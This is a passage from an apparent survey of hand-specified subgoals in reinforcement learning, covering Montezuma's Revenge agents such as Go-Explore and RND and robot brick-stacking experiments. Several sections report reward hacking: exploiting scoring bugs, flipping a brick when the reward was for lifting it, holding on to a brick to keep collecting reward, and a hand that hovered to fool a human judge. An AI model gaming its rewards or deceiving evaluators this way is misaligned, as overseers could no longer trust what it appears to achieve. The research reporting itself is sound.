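In *Deep Abstract Q-Networks*, the expert provides a way of describing the game rather than a list of targets. The description has 12 parts: the explorer's location, the state of each of four keys and six doors, and the number of keys the explorer is holding. The location is the current room and the explorer's square in a 3 × 3 grid over the screen.

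A subgoal is then any change from one description to another, such as moving into the next square or picking up a key. Nobody lists these changes or puts them in order. The agent learns which are possible by exploring from each situation up to 100 times, and a planner directs it towards changes it has rarely tried. The controller receives a reward of 1 when it makes the intended change, and each attempt ends after at most 500 steps.

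Roderick and colleagues described the choice of grid as arbitrary and said that any sufficiently fine grid would work as well. But they had to fix one problem by hand. An explorer who walks off a ledge enters the square below while falling and dies on landing, so with the simplest detector, the controller would earn its full reward for a fatal fall. They therefore ignored changes of square while the explorer was falling.

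This is the clearest example in the room of a subgoal that could have misled an agent. As in Dietterich's maze, the fault would have been in the test for success, and the designers found it by thinking about the particular game. A planner might eventually have learned that this route leads nowhere, but the controller would have kept practising it until then.

A grid can also lead to plans that the explorer can't carry out. If a wall divides a square, the explorer may be able to enter or leave on either side but not cross from one to the other. The planner treats the square as a single place, so it may plan a route straight through the wall. To fix this, someone again has to look at the map and split the square.

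The agent found six of the game's 24 rooms in 50 million frames of training, although nobody had written separate subgoals for each room. It stopped at traps that open and close on a timer. Random exploration never got past them, so the agent never discovered that there was anything on the other side.

### Subgoals from demonstrations

A person can also show an agent where the subgoals are by playing the game. In *Learning High-level Representations from Demonstrations*, Andersen, Vrancx and Bou-Ammar (2018) recorded ten demonstrations of the first room. Their program searched for moments when the explorer's pattern of movement changed, such as from walking to climbing, and grouped similar moments from different recordings. The centre of each group became a subgoal.

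Nobody named the ladders in this experiment, but people still decided what the program could see. The designers gave it the explorer's position and whether the key was still there, instead of the screen images. They chose these hand-made features, the same kind h-DQN used, because they matter most for reward. They also counted a subgoal as reached when the explorer came within a distance of 6, and they stopped each attempt after 1,000 steps.

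The controller received a reward for getting closer to its subgoal and a large bonus for reaching it. The designers used potential-based shaping, so the agent had no reason to go in circles as the bicycle did.

The agent matched the human demonstrators after 2 million training steps. Andersen and colleagues also ran the code that h-DQN's designers had released, both with and without the practice phase, and their agent clearly beat it. Like Le and colleagues, they found that a separate network for each subgoal worked far better than a shared one. h-DQN used a shared network, which may partly explain why other groups struggled to match its original score.

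### Subgoals discovered from experience

Rafati and Noelle (2018), in *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, went furthest in removing the hand-written list. Their program searched the agent's recent experience for places where something unusual happened, such as a large reward or a sudden change of screen, and used these as subgoals. It found other subgoals with K-means clustering, which sorts data into a chosen number of groups, K, and finds the centre of each. With K set to 10, they had 11 subgoals after removing overlaps. These included the key and the doors, and others were on ladders, platforms and the rope.

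The method required the agent to have targets to practise on before it had discovered any. A program can detect that the key gives an unusual reward only after the explorer has taken the key, and random play almost never takes it.

Rafati and Noelle filled this gap with a custom edge detector, which finds sharp boundaries in the picture. They assumed that edges often belong to objects and that objects make good targets. For the first 2.5 million steps, the controller practised reaching the places the detector had found. As in h-DQN, it received an extra image marking its current target. By the end of this phase, the program had found all the subgoals that carry a reward.

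After about 2 million more steps, the agent regularly earned the full 400 points. The total of roughly 4.5 million steps is close to h-DQN's 4.3 million, so discovering the subgoals didn't take much extra training.

This reduced what people had to supply. An assumption about edges applies to far more games than a list containing a key and three ladders. But it is still a human guess about what is worth reaching, and the agent relied on it during the hardest part of the search. If a game's important places have no clear edges, or if most of its edges are decoration, the agent might never reach the first reward.

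### Milestones used for keeping score

*Mind-Studio*, from June 2026, uses its eight hand-written milestones for something other than training rewards. One language model writes a Python program that imitates the game. A second language model, the planner, chooses actions after seeing what the program predicts for each one.

The milestone tests combine pixel thresholds with facts about the game. To complete the rope milestone, the explorer must move at least 16 pixels sideways while touching the rope. To reach the key area, it must enter a fixed rectangle on the screen. The key counts as collected only if it disappears from the scene and the explorer's item count goes up.

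The system uses the milestones to measure how far the planner gets, to tell the planner how many it has completed, and as checkpoints. If the game resets, or if the planner goes 12 steps without progress, the system restores the game to the last milestone. This helps substantially, because a mistake erases only the progress since that milestone. Go-Explore, an exploration algorithm from 2019, also relies on returning to places it has already reached. If losing a life counts as a reset, the checkpoints also block the death shortcut, since the explorer returns to the last milestone instead of reappearing near the doors.

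The milestones count only in order, so the score can miss real progress. An explorer who got the key without using the rope would stay at two milestones out of eight. The planner doesn't learn from the score, so this can't make it behave worse, but a good planner could still get a low score.

The score is also too coarse to show how accurate the predictions are. With the model Qwen3-Coder as planner, Mind-Studio's program predicted the explorer's exact position for 49% of the chosen actions, while two rival sources of predictions did so for 2% and 0%. The planner reached five milestones, the fifth being the key, with each of the three sources and also with perfect predictions from the game itself.

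## Go-Explore with and without domain knowledge

The agents that learned the first room differed in many ways, so it is hard to tell how much each owed to human knowledge. Go-Explore allows a more direct comparison, because Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues at Uber AI Labs (2019) ran the same algorithm on the whole of Montezuma's Revenge with and without facts about the game. They reported a mean score of 666,474 points with those facts and 43,763 without them, and neither version had a list of subgoals.

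### Search first, train later

Go-Explore first searches for a high-scoring way to play, then trains a neural network. The search sorts game states into groups called cells, so that nearly identical states count as one. For each cell, it keeps an archive entry with a saved copy of the game, the actions that led there and the score so far.

The archive begins with only the opening state, and the search repeats four steps:

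1. Pick a cell from the archive at random, with better odds for promising cells, such as those the search has rarely visited.
2. Return to that cell by loading the saved copy of the game.
3. Explore from there with up to 100 random actions, each with a 95% chance of repeating the one before. Stop if the explorer dies.
4. Add any new cells to the archive. If the explorer reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, replace the old entry.

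The unforgiving corridor shows why loading a saved copy of the game helps so much. Crossing it takes about 2.1 million random steps, or 1,200 with subgoals. If the agent instead saves the game at each new position, then repeatedly loads a random save and makes one random move, it needs 420 moves on average, or only 40 if it always loads the furthest save. Setting this up requires no knowledge of the corridor.

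Ecoffet and colleagues designed Go-Explore to fix two weaknesses of agents that earn a bonus for novelty. The first, which they call detachment, is that an agent can lose track of a promising place once the bonus for going there has run out. The second, derailment, is that the agent keeps trying random actions on its way back to a place, so it often fails to get there.

Each cell serves as a temporary target, since the search returns to it before exploring. But nobody picks the cells one by one, and the search gives no reward for reaching them. A useless cell, such as a dead end, wastes some exploration, but the agent can't repeatedly collect a subgoal reward from it.

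The search produces a fixed sequence of actions, which fails as soon as the timing of the game changes. To get a robust agent, Ecoffet and colleagues used the backward algorithm of Salimans and Chen. Training starts near the end of a recorded run. Once the agent can match the recorded score from there, training moves to a slightly earlier point, and this repeats until it reaches the start of the game. During this phase the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose, a standard source of randomness called sticky actions. Training on a single recording that finished level 1 succeeded in 40% of attempts. With ten recordings from different searches, all five attempts succeeded.

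### A tiny picture or a set of facts

Without domain knowledge, Go-Explore converts the screen to greyscale, shrinks it to 11 by 8 pixels and rounds each pixel's brightness to a whole number from 0 to 8. Screens that produce the same tiny picture belong to the same cell. Ecoffet and colleagues found these settings by grid search, trying many combinations and keeping the best.

In the version with domain knowledge, a cell combines the explorer's position, the room, the level, and the rooms where the explorer found any keys it still holds. The position is a square on a grid of about 20 by 13, much finer than the 3 × 3 grid of Roderick and colleagues.

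Small hand-coded programs read these facts from the screen. They find the explorer by looking for pixels with a red value of 228, and they record a change of room when the explorer jumps from one edge of the screen to the other. They find keys by matching patterns in the on-screen inventory, and they count any exit from the treasure room, the last room of a level, as the start of the next level.

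In both versions, an episode ended when the explorer lost a life, because a program that tracks rooms could otherwise record the explorer's reappearance at the entrance as a change of room. As in Le and colleagues' experiment, the rule also prevents the explorer from using death as a shortcut back to the doors.

Human knowledge also influenced which cells the search picked. With it, the search was up to 11 times as likely to pick a cell if the archive had no cell at the same spot with more keys. Each level that a cell lay behind the furthest level reached cut its chance of being picked by a factor of ten. The preference for keys comes close to a hand-specified subgoal, since a person decided that keys matter, but it doesn't specify which key to take or how to reach it.

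### Fifteen times the score

| | Tiny pictures | Facts about the game |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms found by the search | 35 | 238 |
| Game frames needed to finish level 1 | 640 million, in the 57% of searches that finished it | 57.6 million |
| Mean score of the search | 57,439 | 148,220 |
| Mean score of the trained agent | 43,763 | 666,474 |

The trained agents' scores overstate the value of domain knowledge, because the levels are nearly identical from level 3 onwards. The agents that scored 666,474 points had trained on recordings that stop at the end of level 3, but they could continue into later levels and finished about 50 on average. Many stopped only because of a time limit. The agents trained from downscaled images all finished level 1, and one of the five also finished level 2, so none reached the point where the levels start repeating. The number of rooms found by the search is a better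 measure. With domain knowledge, the search found about seven times as many rooms in roughly half as many frames.

Part of the difference came from a bug in the treasure room. Normally the game moves the explorer on to the next level after a while, but a certain sequence of actions lets the explorer stay indefinitely while gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. In 51 of the 57 picture-based searches that finished level 1, the highest-scoring route exploited this bug. The search with domain knowledge favoured cells in the furthest level, so it spent less time collecting gems in earlier treasure rooms, and its highest-scoring routes came from finishing many levels.

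This is the same kind of failure as the circling bicycle, but the misleading reward was the game's own score. To keep the bug from inflating the results, Ecoffet and colleagues discarded every route that ended on a lower level than the furthest one in the archive before they trained the agents. This filter needs the level number, so even the score of 43,763 depended on one fact about the game, although the search itself did not use it.

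Go-Explore needed domain knowledge to score in Pitfall, an Atari game with 255 rooms and only 32 positive rewards. When it used downscaled images of the screen, it found 22 rooms and no reward, probably because many of the rooms look almost the same. It found every room when it used the room number and position instead, and the trained agents averaged 59,494 points.

### What counts as domain knowledge?

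Uber announced Go-Explore in a blog post in November 2018, before the paper was ready. In *Quick Opinions on Go-Explore*, Irpan objected that the advertised score of 2 million points relied on a lot of game-specific knowledge. He considered this a minor problem of presentation, since the version without that knowledge still scored about three times the previous record.

Irpan's more serious objections were about randomness and saved states. Unlike the rival agents, Go-Explore had not been tested with sticky actions, but the 2019 paper added them. The search still relied on loading saved states, which Irpan likened to a person choosing good starting points for the agent. Many tasks outside a simulator don't allow an agent to load a saved state.

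A search in an environment without randomness can also settle on a plan that would work only by luck in a random one. In Irpan's example, an archer can aim at a tiny bullseye worth 100 points or a wide one worth 50. Aiming at the tiny one is better without wind, but training can't make that shot reliable in strong, unpredictable wind. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem, in which the search finds a way to run across a busy road instead of a safe but longer route over a bridge.

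Whether the size of the downscaled image counts as domain knowledge is also disputed. Nobody gave the algorithm a definition of a key, but a grid search selected the image settings that worked best on Montezuma's Revenge. With the same settings, Go-Explore found no reward in Pitfall, which suggests they may have suited Montezuma's Revenge in particular.

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, largely answered this concern by having the program choose the settings itself. At regular intervals, it tries different settings on a sample of recent screens and picks the one with the highest value of

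O = H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

where n is the number of cells that the setting produces, T is a target number of cells, and H measures how evenly the screens are spread over the cells, with 1 for perfectly even. A setting that hits the target and spreads the screens evenly gets a value of 1. One that produces four times too many cells gets at most 0.5. With this rule, the trained agents averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, almost exactly the earlier score, and 6,954 on Pitfall. Tuning the picture by hand was therefore unnecessary.

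The Go-Explore paper defended the use of facts about the game, arguing that an algorithm is more useful if it can use easily supplied knowledge and that the final network still plays from the screen alone. It also argued that a human demonstration is a much stronger form of help, yet Go-Explore scored over nine times as much as the best agent trained on one. It defended the use of saved states on the grounds that most reinforcement learning already happens in simulators. It proposed separate benchmarks for tasks with randomness throughout training and tasks with randomness only in testing.

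Like Dietterich's defence of the programmer's role, this is a practical argument. It doesn't address Irpan's point, since he cared about Montezuma's Revenge as a test of methods for other tasks, including ones without saved states. The knowledge was also easy to supply partly because the explorer has a distinctive colour, whereas finding a robot's gripper in a camera image takes more work.

Other researchers have continued to use domain knowledge. *TopoExplore* (2026) uses Go-Explore's cells for Montezuma's Revenge, but reads them from the console's memory, and adds a hand-set door detector based on the door's colour.

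Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that trains a network to travel back to a chosen cell instead of loading a saved state. This version, trained with sticky actions from the start, averaged 97,728 points, which shows that the method can work without saved states. But they tested it only with domain knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show how the method performs without either.

### Later agents without subgoals

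By 2018, a flat agent could get well past the first room with no subgoals, saved states or exploration bonus. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an ordinary flat agent averaged 2,497 points, about six times h-DQN's score. Its experiments mostly ran for about 490 million steps, compared with 4.3 million for h-DQN. So even beyond the first room, hand-specified subgoals could reduce the experience an agent needed but were never strictly necessary.

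Burda and colleagues did much better with a novelty bonus called random network distillation (RND). One neural network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to predict the first one's output on the screens the agent sees. The prediction error is large on unfamiliar screens and shrinks as they become familiar, so it can serve as the bonus. The agent averaged 8,152 points, above the average human score of 4,753, and the best version often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Even without reward from the game, agents found more than half the rooms.

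The bonus can also reward the wrong behavior, so removing hand-specified subgoals doesn't remove that risk. Once the RND agent had collected the points it had learned to get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because such dangerous moments remained rare in its experience. Another agent, which received a bonus for errors in predicting what happens next, moved back and forth between two rooms and scored 400 points. With sticky actions, it couldn't predict exactly when it would cross the boundary, so the bonus never ran out.

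RND also struggled with long-term plans. To finish the first level, the explorer must save two keys for the last two doors, even though using them on earlier doors earns points immediately. The RND agent rarely saved them. A newer agent, in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), earns a bonus when its predictions improve. It began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

The highest score without a list of subgoals or Go-Explore's domain knowledge comes from a search that, like Go-Explore, loads saved states. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) introduced this search, GowU, which doesn't require defining cells. It runs 128 copies of the game in four groups, and each copy mostly holds down one randomly chosen action for 5 to 15 steps. The program then replaces any copy in which the explorer died with a duplicate of the highest-scoring surviving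 copy in its group, using RND's prediction error to break ties. After training with a version of the backward algorithm, the agents averaged 196,312 points.

GowU also found a new bug. If the explorer jumps from a rope onto a certain skull's platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points. The key in the first room eventually reappears, so the explorer can repeat this forever. Mhammedi and Cohan wrote a detector that recognises the room and the jump, and the program treats the explorer as dead when it detects them. This agent therefore also needed some hand-written knowledge of the game, but only to block a loophole in the game's scoring.

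| Agent | Facts about the game used in the search | Loads saved states | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND (2018) | None | No | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore (2019) | None, but picture settings tuned on the game | Yes | 43,763 |
| Go-Explore (2019) | Position, room, level and keys | Yes | 666,474 |
| Go-Explore (2020) | None | Yes | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore (2020) | Position, room, level and keys | Yes | 1,731,645 |
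| Go-Explore (2020) | Position, room, level and keys | No | 97,728 |
| BYOL-Hindsight (2023) | None | No | About 14,500 |
| GowU (2026) | None, except the bug detector | Yes | 196,312 |

BYOL-Hindsight, another agent with a novelty bonus, has the highest score in the table among agents that neither load saved states nor use facts about the game. All the scores far above it come from agents that do one or both. These aids replaced the list of subgoals, but a designer without a simulator or an easily readable screen may not have them.

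Wayfarer, the agent in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026), uses neither aid and finds something like subgoals on its own. It learns numerical features of the screen that change slowly as it plays. These features tend to distinguish parts of the game with few connections between them. For each feature, Wayfarer learns one option that raises the value and one that lowers it. After about 800,000 frames, the agent had seen only the first room, but one option already took the explorer to the right and down ladders, and this also worked in rooms the agent had never visited.

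Lintunen and Machado argue that an agent should discover its subgoals rather than be given them. On Montezuma's Revenge, Wayfarer outperformed the three agents they compared it with but did not beat their human reference score after 200 million frames. An agent can now discover useful behaviours in the first room without a list of subgoals, but playing the rest of the game well from a single stream of experience remains difficult.

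## A robot arm rewarded for reaching, grasping and stacking

The unhelpful subgoals in Montezuma's Revenge mostly wasted practice time. A robotics experiment gives clearer evidence that hand-specified subgoals can mislead an agent. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a flat (non-hierarchical) agent to pick up a Lego Duplo brick with a simulated arm and stack it on another. They rewarded the agent for subgoals, such as grasping the brick, as well as for the finished stack. Trained policies stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions, but while designing the rewards the researchers encountered three kinds of unwanted behaviour.

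### Five rewards in four combinations

The arm has six joints and three fingers, and the agent sets the speed of each 20 times a second. An episode lasts 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The agent receives from the simulator the positions of both bricks and the distance from each brick to the point where the fingertips would meet. Without those distances, the agent needed two to three times as much experience.

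The learning algorithm was an extended version of DDPG, a relative of DQN that can output continuous quantities such as joint speeds. The designers gave it up to five rewards:

| Condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| The fingers are in a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| The bricks are stacked | 1.0 |
| Distance from the fingers to the first brick | 0 to 0.125, more when closer |
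| Distance from the held brick to its place on the second brick | 0.25 to 0.5, more when closer |

The 3 cm rule detects the grasping subgoal. It checks the brick's height, not the fingers, because the designers reasoned that the brick could only be that high if the arm was holding it.

The agent receives these rewards at every step while the condition holds. Popov and colleagues don't say this explicitly, but they report that policies with an average return above 100 reliably stack the bricks. If each reward came only once per episode, the total could never exceed a few points. A return above 100 in 150 steps means that the agent earns the full 1.0 for most of the episode. The grasp reward is therefore a hybrid, because it depends on a subgoal but an agent that keeps holding the brick collects it at every step, like a dense shaping reward.

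The researchers trained ten agents with each of four combinations:

| Rewards | Result |
|---|---|
| Stacking only | No progress |
| Grasping and stacking | Learned to grasp, very slowly |
| Reaching, grasping and stacking | Learned to grasp much sooner, but got no further |
| All of these plus the distance terms | Learned the full task |

The full set of rewards needed fewer than 10 million steps, which would take 16 real robots less than ten hours.

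Agents with the grasp reward never went on to stack, which is a little surprising because the stacking reward alone was enough in a separate experiment that started with the brick already in the gripper. The first successful policies there appeared after about 200,000 steps, so random movements can find the stack from that starting position. One likely reason for the difference is that an agent rewarded 0.25 per step for holding the brick loses that reward whenever it drops it, a risk the agent in the separate experiment did not face. The starting position in that experiment was also chosen to suit stacking, and a grasp the agent learned by itself might not suit it.

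### A grasp that doesn't suit the next step

In one reported failure, the rewards for reaching and grasping led to "a grasp unsuitable for stacking". Under the 3 cm rule, an arm that pinches the brick by a corner or holds it tilted earns the same 0.25 as one that holds it level.

Dietterich's two-door room had the same problem, since both exits earned the same reward. In principle, a flat agent can correct it, because its return also includes the later reward for stacking, which favours grasps that make stacking possible. But this only helps once the agent has stacked the bricks at least a few times. Until then, it learns whichever grasp is easiest, and if that grasp makes stacking nearly impossible, it never learns a better one.

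### Holding on to the brick

Another agent didn't stack the bricks because it would stop receiving the grasping reward before it started receiving the stacking reward.

The size of a Duplo brick may explain the gap. A real one is about 2 cm tall, so when it sits on another brick, its centre is just under 3 cm above the table and its underside is lower still. If the simulated bricks were the same size, the arm would lose the grasp reward while lowering the brick the last centimetre or so, before letting go.

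Under the rewards in the table, an arm can earn many points without stacking the bricks. If it picks up the brick after 10 steps and holds it for the other 140, it earns 140 × 0.25 = 35 points, or up to 140 × 0.5 = 70 if it holds the brick close to its place on the other one. An arm that finishes the stack by step 50 earns 100 points from the remaining 100 steps alone, so stacking is the better policy for an agent that can do it.

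For an agent that is still learning, the comparison is different. Say 100 steps remain and the arm is holding the brick near its place:

- If it keeps holding, it earns 100 × 0.5 = 50 points.
- If it tries to stack, spends 10 unpaid steps and succeeds, it earns 90.
- If it tries, drops the brick and needs another 30 steps to fetch it, it earns 60 × 0.5 = 30.

Trying to stack raises the expected reward only if it succeeds more than one time in three. Early in training, attempts succeed far less often than that, so the agent learns to avoid the practice it needs. If holding the brick earned only 0.25 per step, one success in about seven or eight would be enough. The distance term draws the brick towards the right place, but it also increases the reward the agent risks by trying to stack. The benefit evidently outweighed this drawback here, since only the agents with distance terms learned to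 stack.

A perfect learner would stack the bricks under this reward, so the failure affects only an agent that hasn't yet learned how to stack them. The circling bicycle's reward, by contrast, made circling at least as good as arriving, so even a perfect learner would have circled.

### The flipped brick

In the best-known failure, the arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it. Popov and colleagues attribute this to "a grasping reward calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick". Measuring the height of one point on the brick doesn't distinguish lifting from turning, because turning the brick upside down raises a point on its underside.

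DeepMind, where the experiment took place, published another account of it in 2020, by Krakovna and colleagues, which differs slightly from the 2017 paper. In the later account, the agent was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face when the agent wasn't touching the block, and it flipped the block to avoid the harder task of picking it up and placing it on the blue one. The 2017 paper doesn't mention the bottom face or the condition about touching. It also describes the faulty reward as the one for grasping, whereas the 2020 account describes it as the reward for the whole task.

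In the 2017 version, the example is evidence that a person can write a faulty detector for a subgoal. In the 2020 version, the person specified the goal itself wrongly, which could also happen with an agent that has no subgoals. The 2017 wording is probably more reliable because it comes from the people who ran the experiment. It would also be odd for a grasping reward to require that the arm not touch the block.

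Krakovna and colleagues suggested adding two requirements: the red block's top face must be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. A lifting reward can be fixed more simply by basing it on the height of the object's lowest point, whichever point that is at the time, because flipping a brick on the table doesn't raise this height. A group that included several of the same researchers used this reward in a later experiment.

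Asking a person to judge the result doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Krakovna and colleagues also describe a simulated hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, which made the person watching think the hand had grasped the object.

### Starting partway through the task

Popov and colleagues also compared two ways of changing where episodes begin, to try to make the task easier without adding rewards.

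In the simpler one, some episodes began with both bricks on the table and others with the first brick already in the gripper. This helped every combination that included a subgoal reward, and some agents could now learn the full task from the grasping and stacking rewards alone. Agents with only the stacking reward still learned nothing, probably because a single halfway starting point left too large a gap between having the first brick on the table and having it in the gripper.

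The other method closed that gap by varying where episodes started. A controller that could already do the task ran for a random number of steps before the learning agent took over, so some episodes started near the beginning of the task and others just before the end. All ten agents learned to stack from the stacking reward alone within 1 million steps, less than a tenth of the 10 million that the researchers gave as the limit for the full set of rewards. Training episodes were also shorter, at 50 steps, although test episodes still lasted 150.

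Starting states can't cause the agent to hold on to the brick, because it earns nothing for holding it, and no one has to decide how much reward a grasp should earn. But the method requires a working controller or a human demonstrator, which is hard to obtain for a task that no one has solved yet. The controller in this experiment had presumably learned from the designed rewards, so the 1 million steps would not include its training. Salimans and Chen's backward algorithm has the same requirement, which Go-Explore met by searching for a solution first.

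Later work has reduced the help needed. In *DemoStart*, Bauza, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an arm with a three-fingered hand in simulation, using a sparse reward and a few demonstrations. The resulting policies also worked on a real robot, where they did better than policies trained to imitate 100 times as many demonstrations.

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, dispensed with demonstrations. A user of their system, OmniReset, names the object to move, where it should end up and the area in which the robot may work. A program then generates four kinds of starting states:

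- The gripper is somewhere in the work area and the object is on the table.
- The gripper is right next to the object.
- The gripper is holding the object in the air.
- The object is at or near its goal, with the gripper touching it.

The program produces the states near the goal by placing the object at the goal and nudging it loose with small random forces. An existing tool finds 1,000 feasible grasps for each object. A person still decided that grasping matters, but expressed this through starting states instead of a reward.

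The OmniReset agent receives small dense rewards. It gets at most 0.1 per step for being close to the object and at most another 0.1 for having the object close to its goal, compared with 1.0 for success. Neither of the small rewards depends on a grasp, so letting go of the object doesn't reduce them. The weights were the same for all six main tasks, including stacking a cube.

In simulation, the agents succeeded in 95% of attempts at inserting a peg, 94% at screwing in a table leg and 90% at inserting a drawer. The drawer agent usually flips the drawer over and pushes it into the cabinet without holding it firmly. This is a good solution, and a reward for grasping would have discouraged it.

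Policies that worked from camera images did worse on a real robot, succeeding 85%, 56% and 15% of the time on the same three tasks. Yin and colleagues also note that the method depends on the grasp-finding tool, which can fail on objects with complicated shapes.

### A separate policy for each reward

In scheduled auxiliary control, or SAC-X, the designer still writes extra rewards but never adds them together. Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning by Playing*, introduced the method, and four of them had worked on the 2017 experiment. The agent learns a separate policy for each reward, including one for the main task. A scheduler decides which policy controls the arm. In simulation, training works as follows:

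1. The scheduler picks a policy, which controls the arm for 180 steps. It then picks again for the second half of the episode.
2. At every step, the program calculates all the rewards, whichever policy is in control.
3. Every policy learns from all of this experience, but counts only its own reward.
4. The scheduler keeps track of how much main-task reward followed each choice in the last 50 episodes, and makes the more successful choices more often.

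SAC-X resembles h-DQN, with the scheduler acting as the meta-controller. The main difference is that SAC-X also trains a policy that performs the whole main task by itself. Once that policy works, the agent no longer needs the subgoals.

For stacking, the designers supplied 13 extra rewards. One was for touching something with the fingers, one was for touching nothing, and two were for moving the objects, one for each object. The other nine were for placing one object relative to the other, such as above it, below it, to its left, or within 10 cm of it. None was for grasping. The main reward was 1 when the smaller block was touching other objects but not the robot or the ground, so the arm had to let go of the block to earn it.

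*What, not how* (2020) points out that the method assumes the program can calculate every extra reward in any situation. The designers tried to keep this manageable by choosing rewards that a robot could calculate from its touch sensors and one or two cameras.

SAC-X learned to stack reliably with either a learned scheduler (SAC-Q) or a random one. DDPG, trained with only the main reward, failed. SAC-X learned later and less reliably when it trained all the policies but let only the stacking policy control the arm. The extra policies therefore helped mainly by moving the arm into useful situations. For instance, a policy that has learned to move a block leaves the hand near the block, where another policy is more likely to lift it by accident.

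The same 13 rewards also worked when the designers replaced the upper block with a banana-shaped object. For a task that involved putting blocks in a box, they added one reward per block for holding it above and close to the box. This list of rewards is much easier to reuse than the 2017 table.

Learning from the more general rewards seems to have taken more experience. The version with the random scheduler needed about 5,000 episodes on each of 36 simulated arms, or roughly 65 million steps in total, compared with fewer than 10 million in 2017. The comparison is rough because the algorithms differed and the SAC-X researchers deliberately gave up some efficiency to finish their experiments sooner. On a real arm, with simpler controls and three extra rewards, SAC-Q learned to lift a block in about ten hours and then succeeded in every one of about 50 trials.

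### Ten real robots and the same components

Two later DeepMind projects used almost the same subgoals for stacking. One combined them into a single reward, and the other used a separate reward for each. In both projects, the robot arm had to stack a red object on a blue one, with a green object in the way. The objects came in five sets, and some had slanted sides or shapes that roll.

Lee, Devin and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Pick-and-Place*, trained policies in simulation with a reward built like a staircase. Its five stages are grasping, lifting, hovering over the blue object, stacking and moving the gripper away. Only the highest stage that the agent has reached counts. If there are k stages below it and the agent's progress within it is R, a number from 0 to 1, the reward per step is

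r = (k + R) / 5

Placing the red object correctly earns a reward of (3 + 1)/5 = 0.8, whether or not the gripper is still holding it. Moving the gripper away then raises the reward to as much as 1.0. A successful release therefore never reduces the reward, which removes the incentive that made the 2017 arm hold on.

The agent still has some reason to be cautious about letting go. With 100 steps left, holding the object in place earns 80 points and a quick, successful release earns nearly 100. If a failed release sets the agent back 40 steps, as in the earlier example, letting go earns more on average only if it works more than about three times in five. An agent can probably reach that rate with practice, because releasing an object already in place is much easier than stacking it.

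Lee and colleagues found it "surprisingly difficult" to define what counts as stacked. On the real robots, they required the centre of the red object to be more than 2.5 cm above that of the blue one and less than 3 cm to the side, with the gripper fully open. Without the gripper condition, an arm could pass by holding the red object in the right place. They also had to write a program that found the objects by colour in images from three cameras.

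*Mastering Stacking of Diverse Shapes with Large-Scale Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (Lampe, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2023) split the staircase back into separate rewards and used SAC-Q. Six policies each learned one task: opening the gripper, reaching and grasping, lifting, placing, stacking, or stacking and then leaving. Ten real robots collected about 330,000 episodes. At the end of this phase, the arms succeeded 26% of the time, but further training on the stored data raised this to 92%. After another 70,000 episodes and a second round of training, the success rate was 96%, compared with 82% for the best earlier result.

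The final policy also learned a behavior that none of the six rewards specified. In one set of objects, the blue object can lie on a sloping side, so nothing will stay on top of it. The arm learned to use the red object to push the blue one against the edge of the basket and tip it over before stacking.

A test in simulation compared separate rewards with the staircase more directly. The agent learned to stack when it used separate rewards both for collecting 40,000 episodes and for learning from them. When it used the staircase for either step, it couldn't stack consistently. Lee and colleagues had used the staircase successfully with unlimited simulated experience, so this result suggests only that separate policies make better use of limited data. On the real robots, training all six policies on the stored episodes gave a success rate of 86%, and training only the final one gave 74%.

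### Which failures do separate policies prevent?

Using separate policies removes the incentive to hold on to the brick. The lifting policy may still hold it for as long as that policy is in control, but the scheduler soon switches to another. The stacking policy gets no reward for holding the brick, so it loses no reward by trying to stack it.

Designers who prefer one combined reward still tend to include a hand-specified term for releasing the object. In *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025), robots carry an object together by its handles, and their reward has six stages. One stage rewards raising the object, a later one rewards lowering it, and the last rewards releasing it at the goal.

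Unsuitable grasps are also less of a problem in SAC-X, because the stacking policy does its own grasping and is rewarded for a grasp only if it leads to a stack. It also practises from situations the other policies leave behind, including bad grasps, so it can learn to recover from them.

This protection disappears if one policy does the grasping and another has to continue from there. In *HANDFUL*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a four-fingered hand that has to pick up a block and then do something else while holding it. They trained nine grasping policies, each with its own choice of fingers or hand position. These succeeded about 95% of the time on average, and a reward for grasping would have been about the same for all nine. But when the next step was to pick up a second object, the success rate ranged from 0% to 78% depending on which grasp came first.

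They chose the grasp according to how well the second step went. They trained a second policy for each grasp and kept the best six, then the best three, and finally the best one. Training the first policy to keep some fingers free also raised the hand's success rate at picking up the second object from zero to 77%.

Foong and colleagues also trained a single policy on both steps, with a reward that changed partway through the episode. The policy never succeeded on three of the five tasks. It often attempted the second step without having learned to hold the first object firmly, whereas the 2017 arm had the opposite problem of not letting go.

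Training a separate policy for each subgoal doesn't correct a reward that detects the subgoal wrongly. If the lifting reward used the wrong point on the brick, the lifting policy would still learn to flip the brick. This would do less damage than the same mistake in a combined reward, because the stacking policy would earn nothing for a flip and the scheduler would gain little by choosing the lifting policy. But the agent would lose the help that lifting was supposed to provide, and might never discover how to stack. If the mistake were in the main reward, as in the 2020 account of the flipped brick, both the stacking policy and the scheduler would be trained toward the wrong result.

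## When rewarding a subgoal changes what the agent learns

When a robot arm fails to stack a brick, it can be hard to tell whether the wrong behaviour earns the most reward or the agent just hasn't learned the right one yet. In an environment with only a few states, we can calculate the best behaviour under any reward. These calculations show when a subgoal reward changes which behaviour is best, and how far a second level protects against this.

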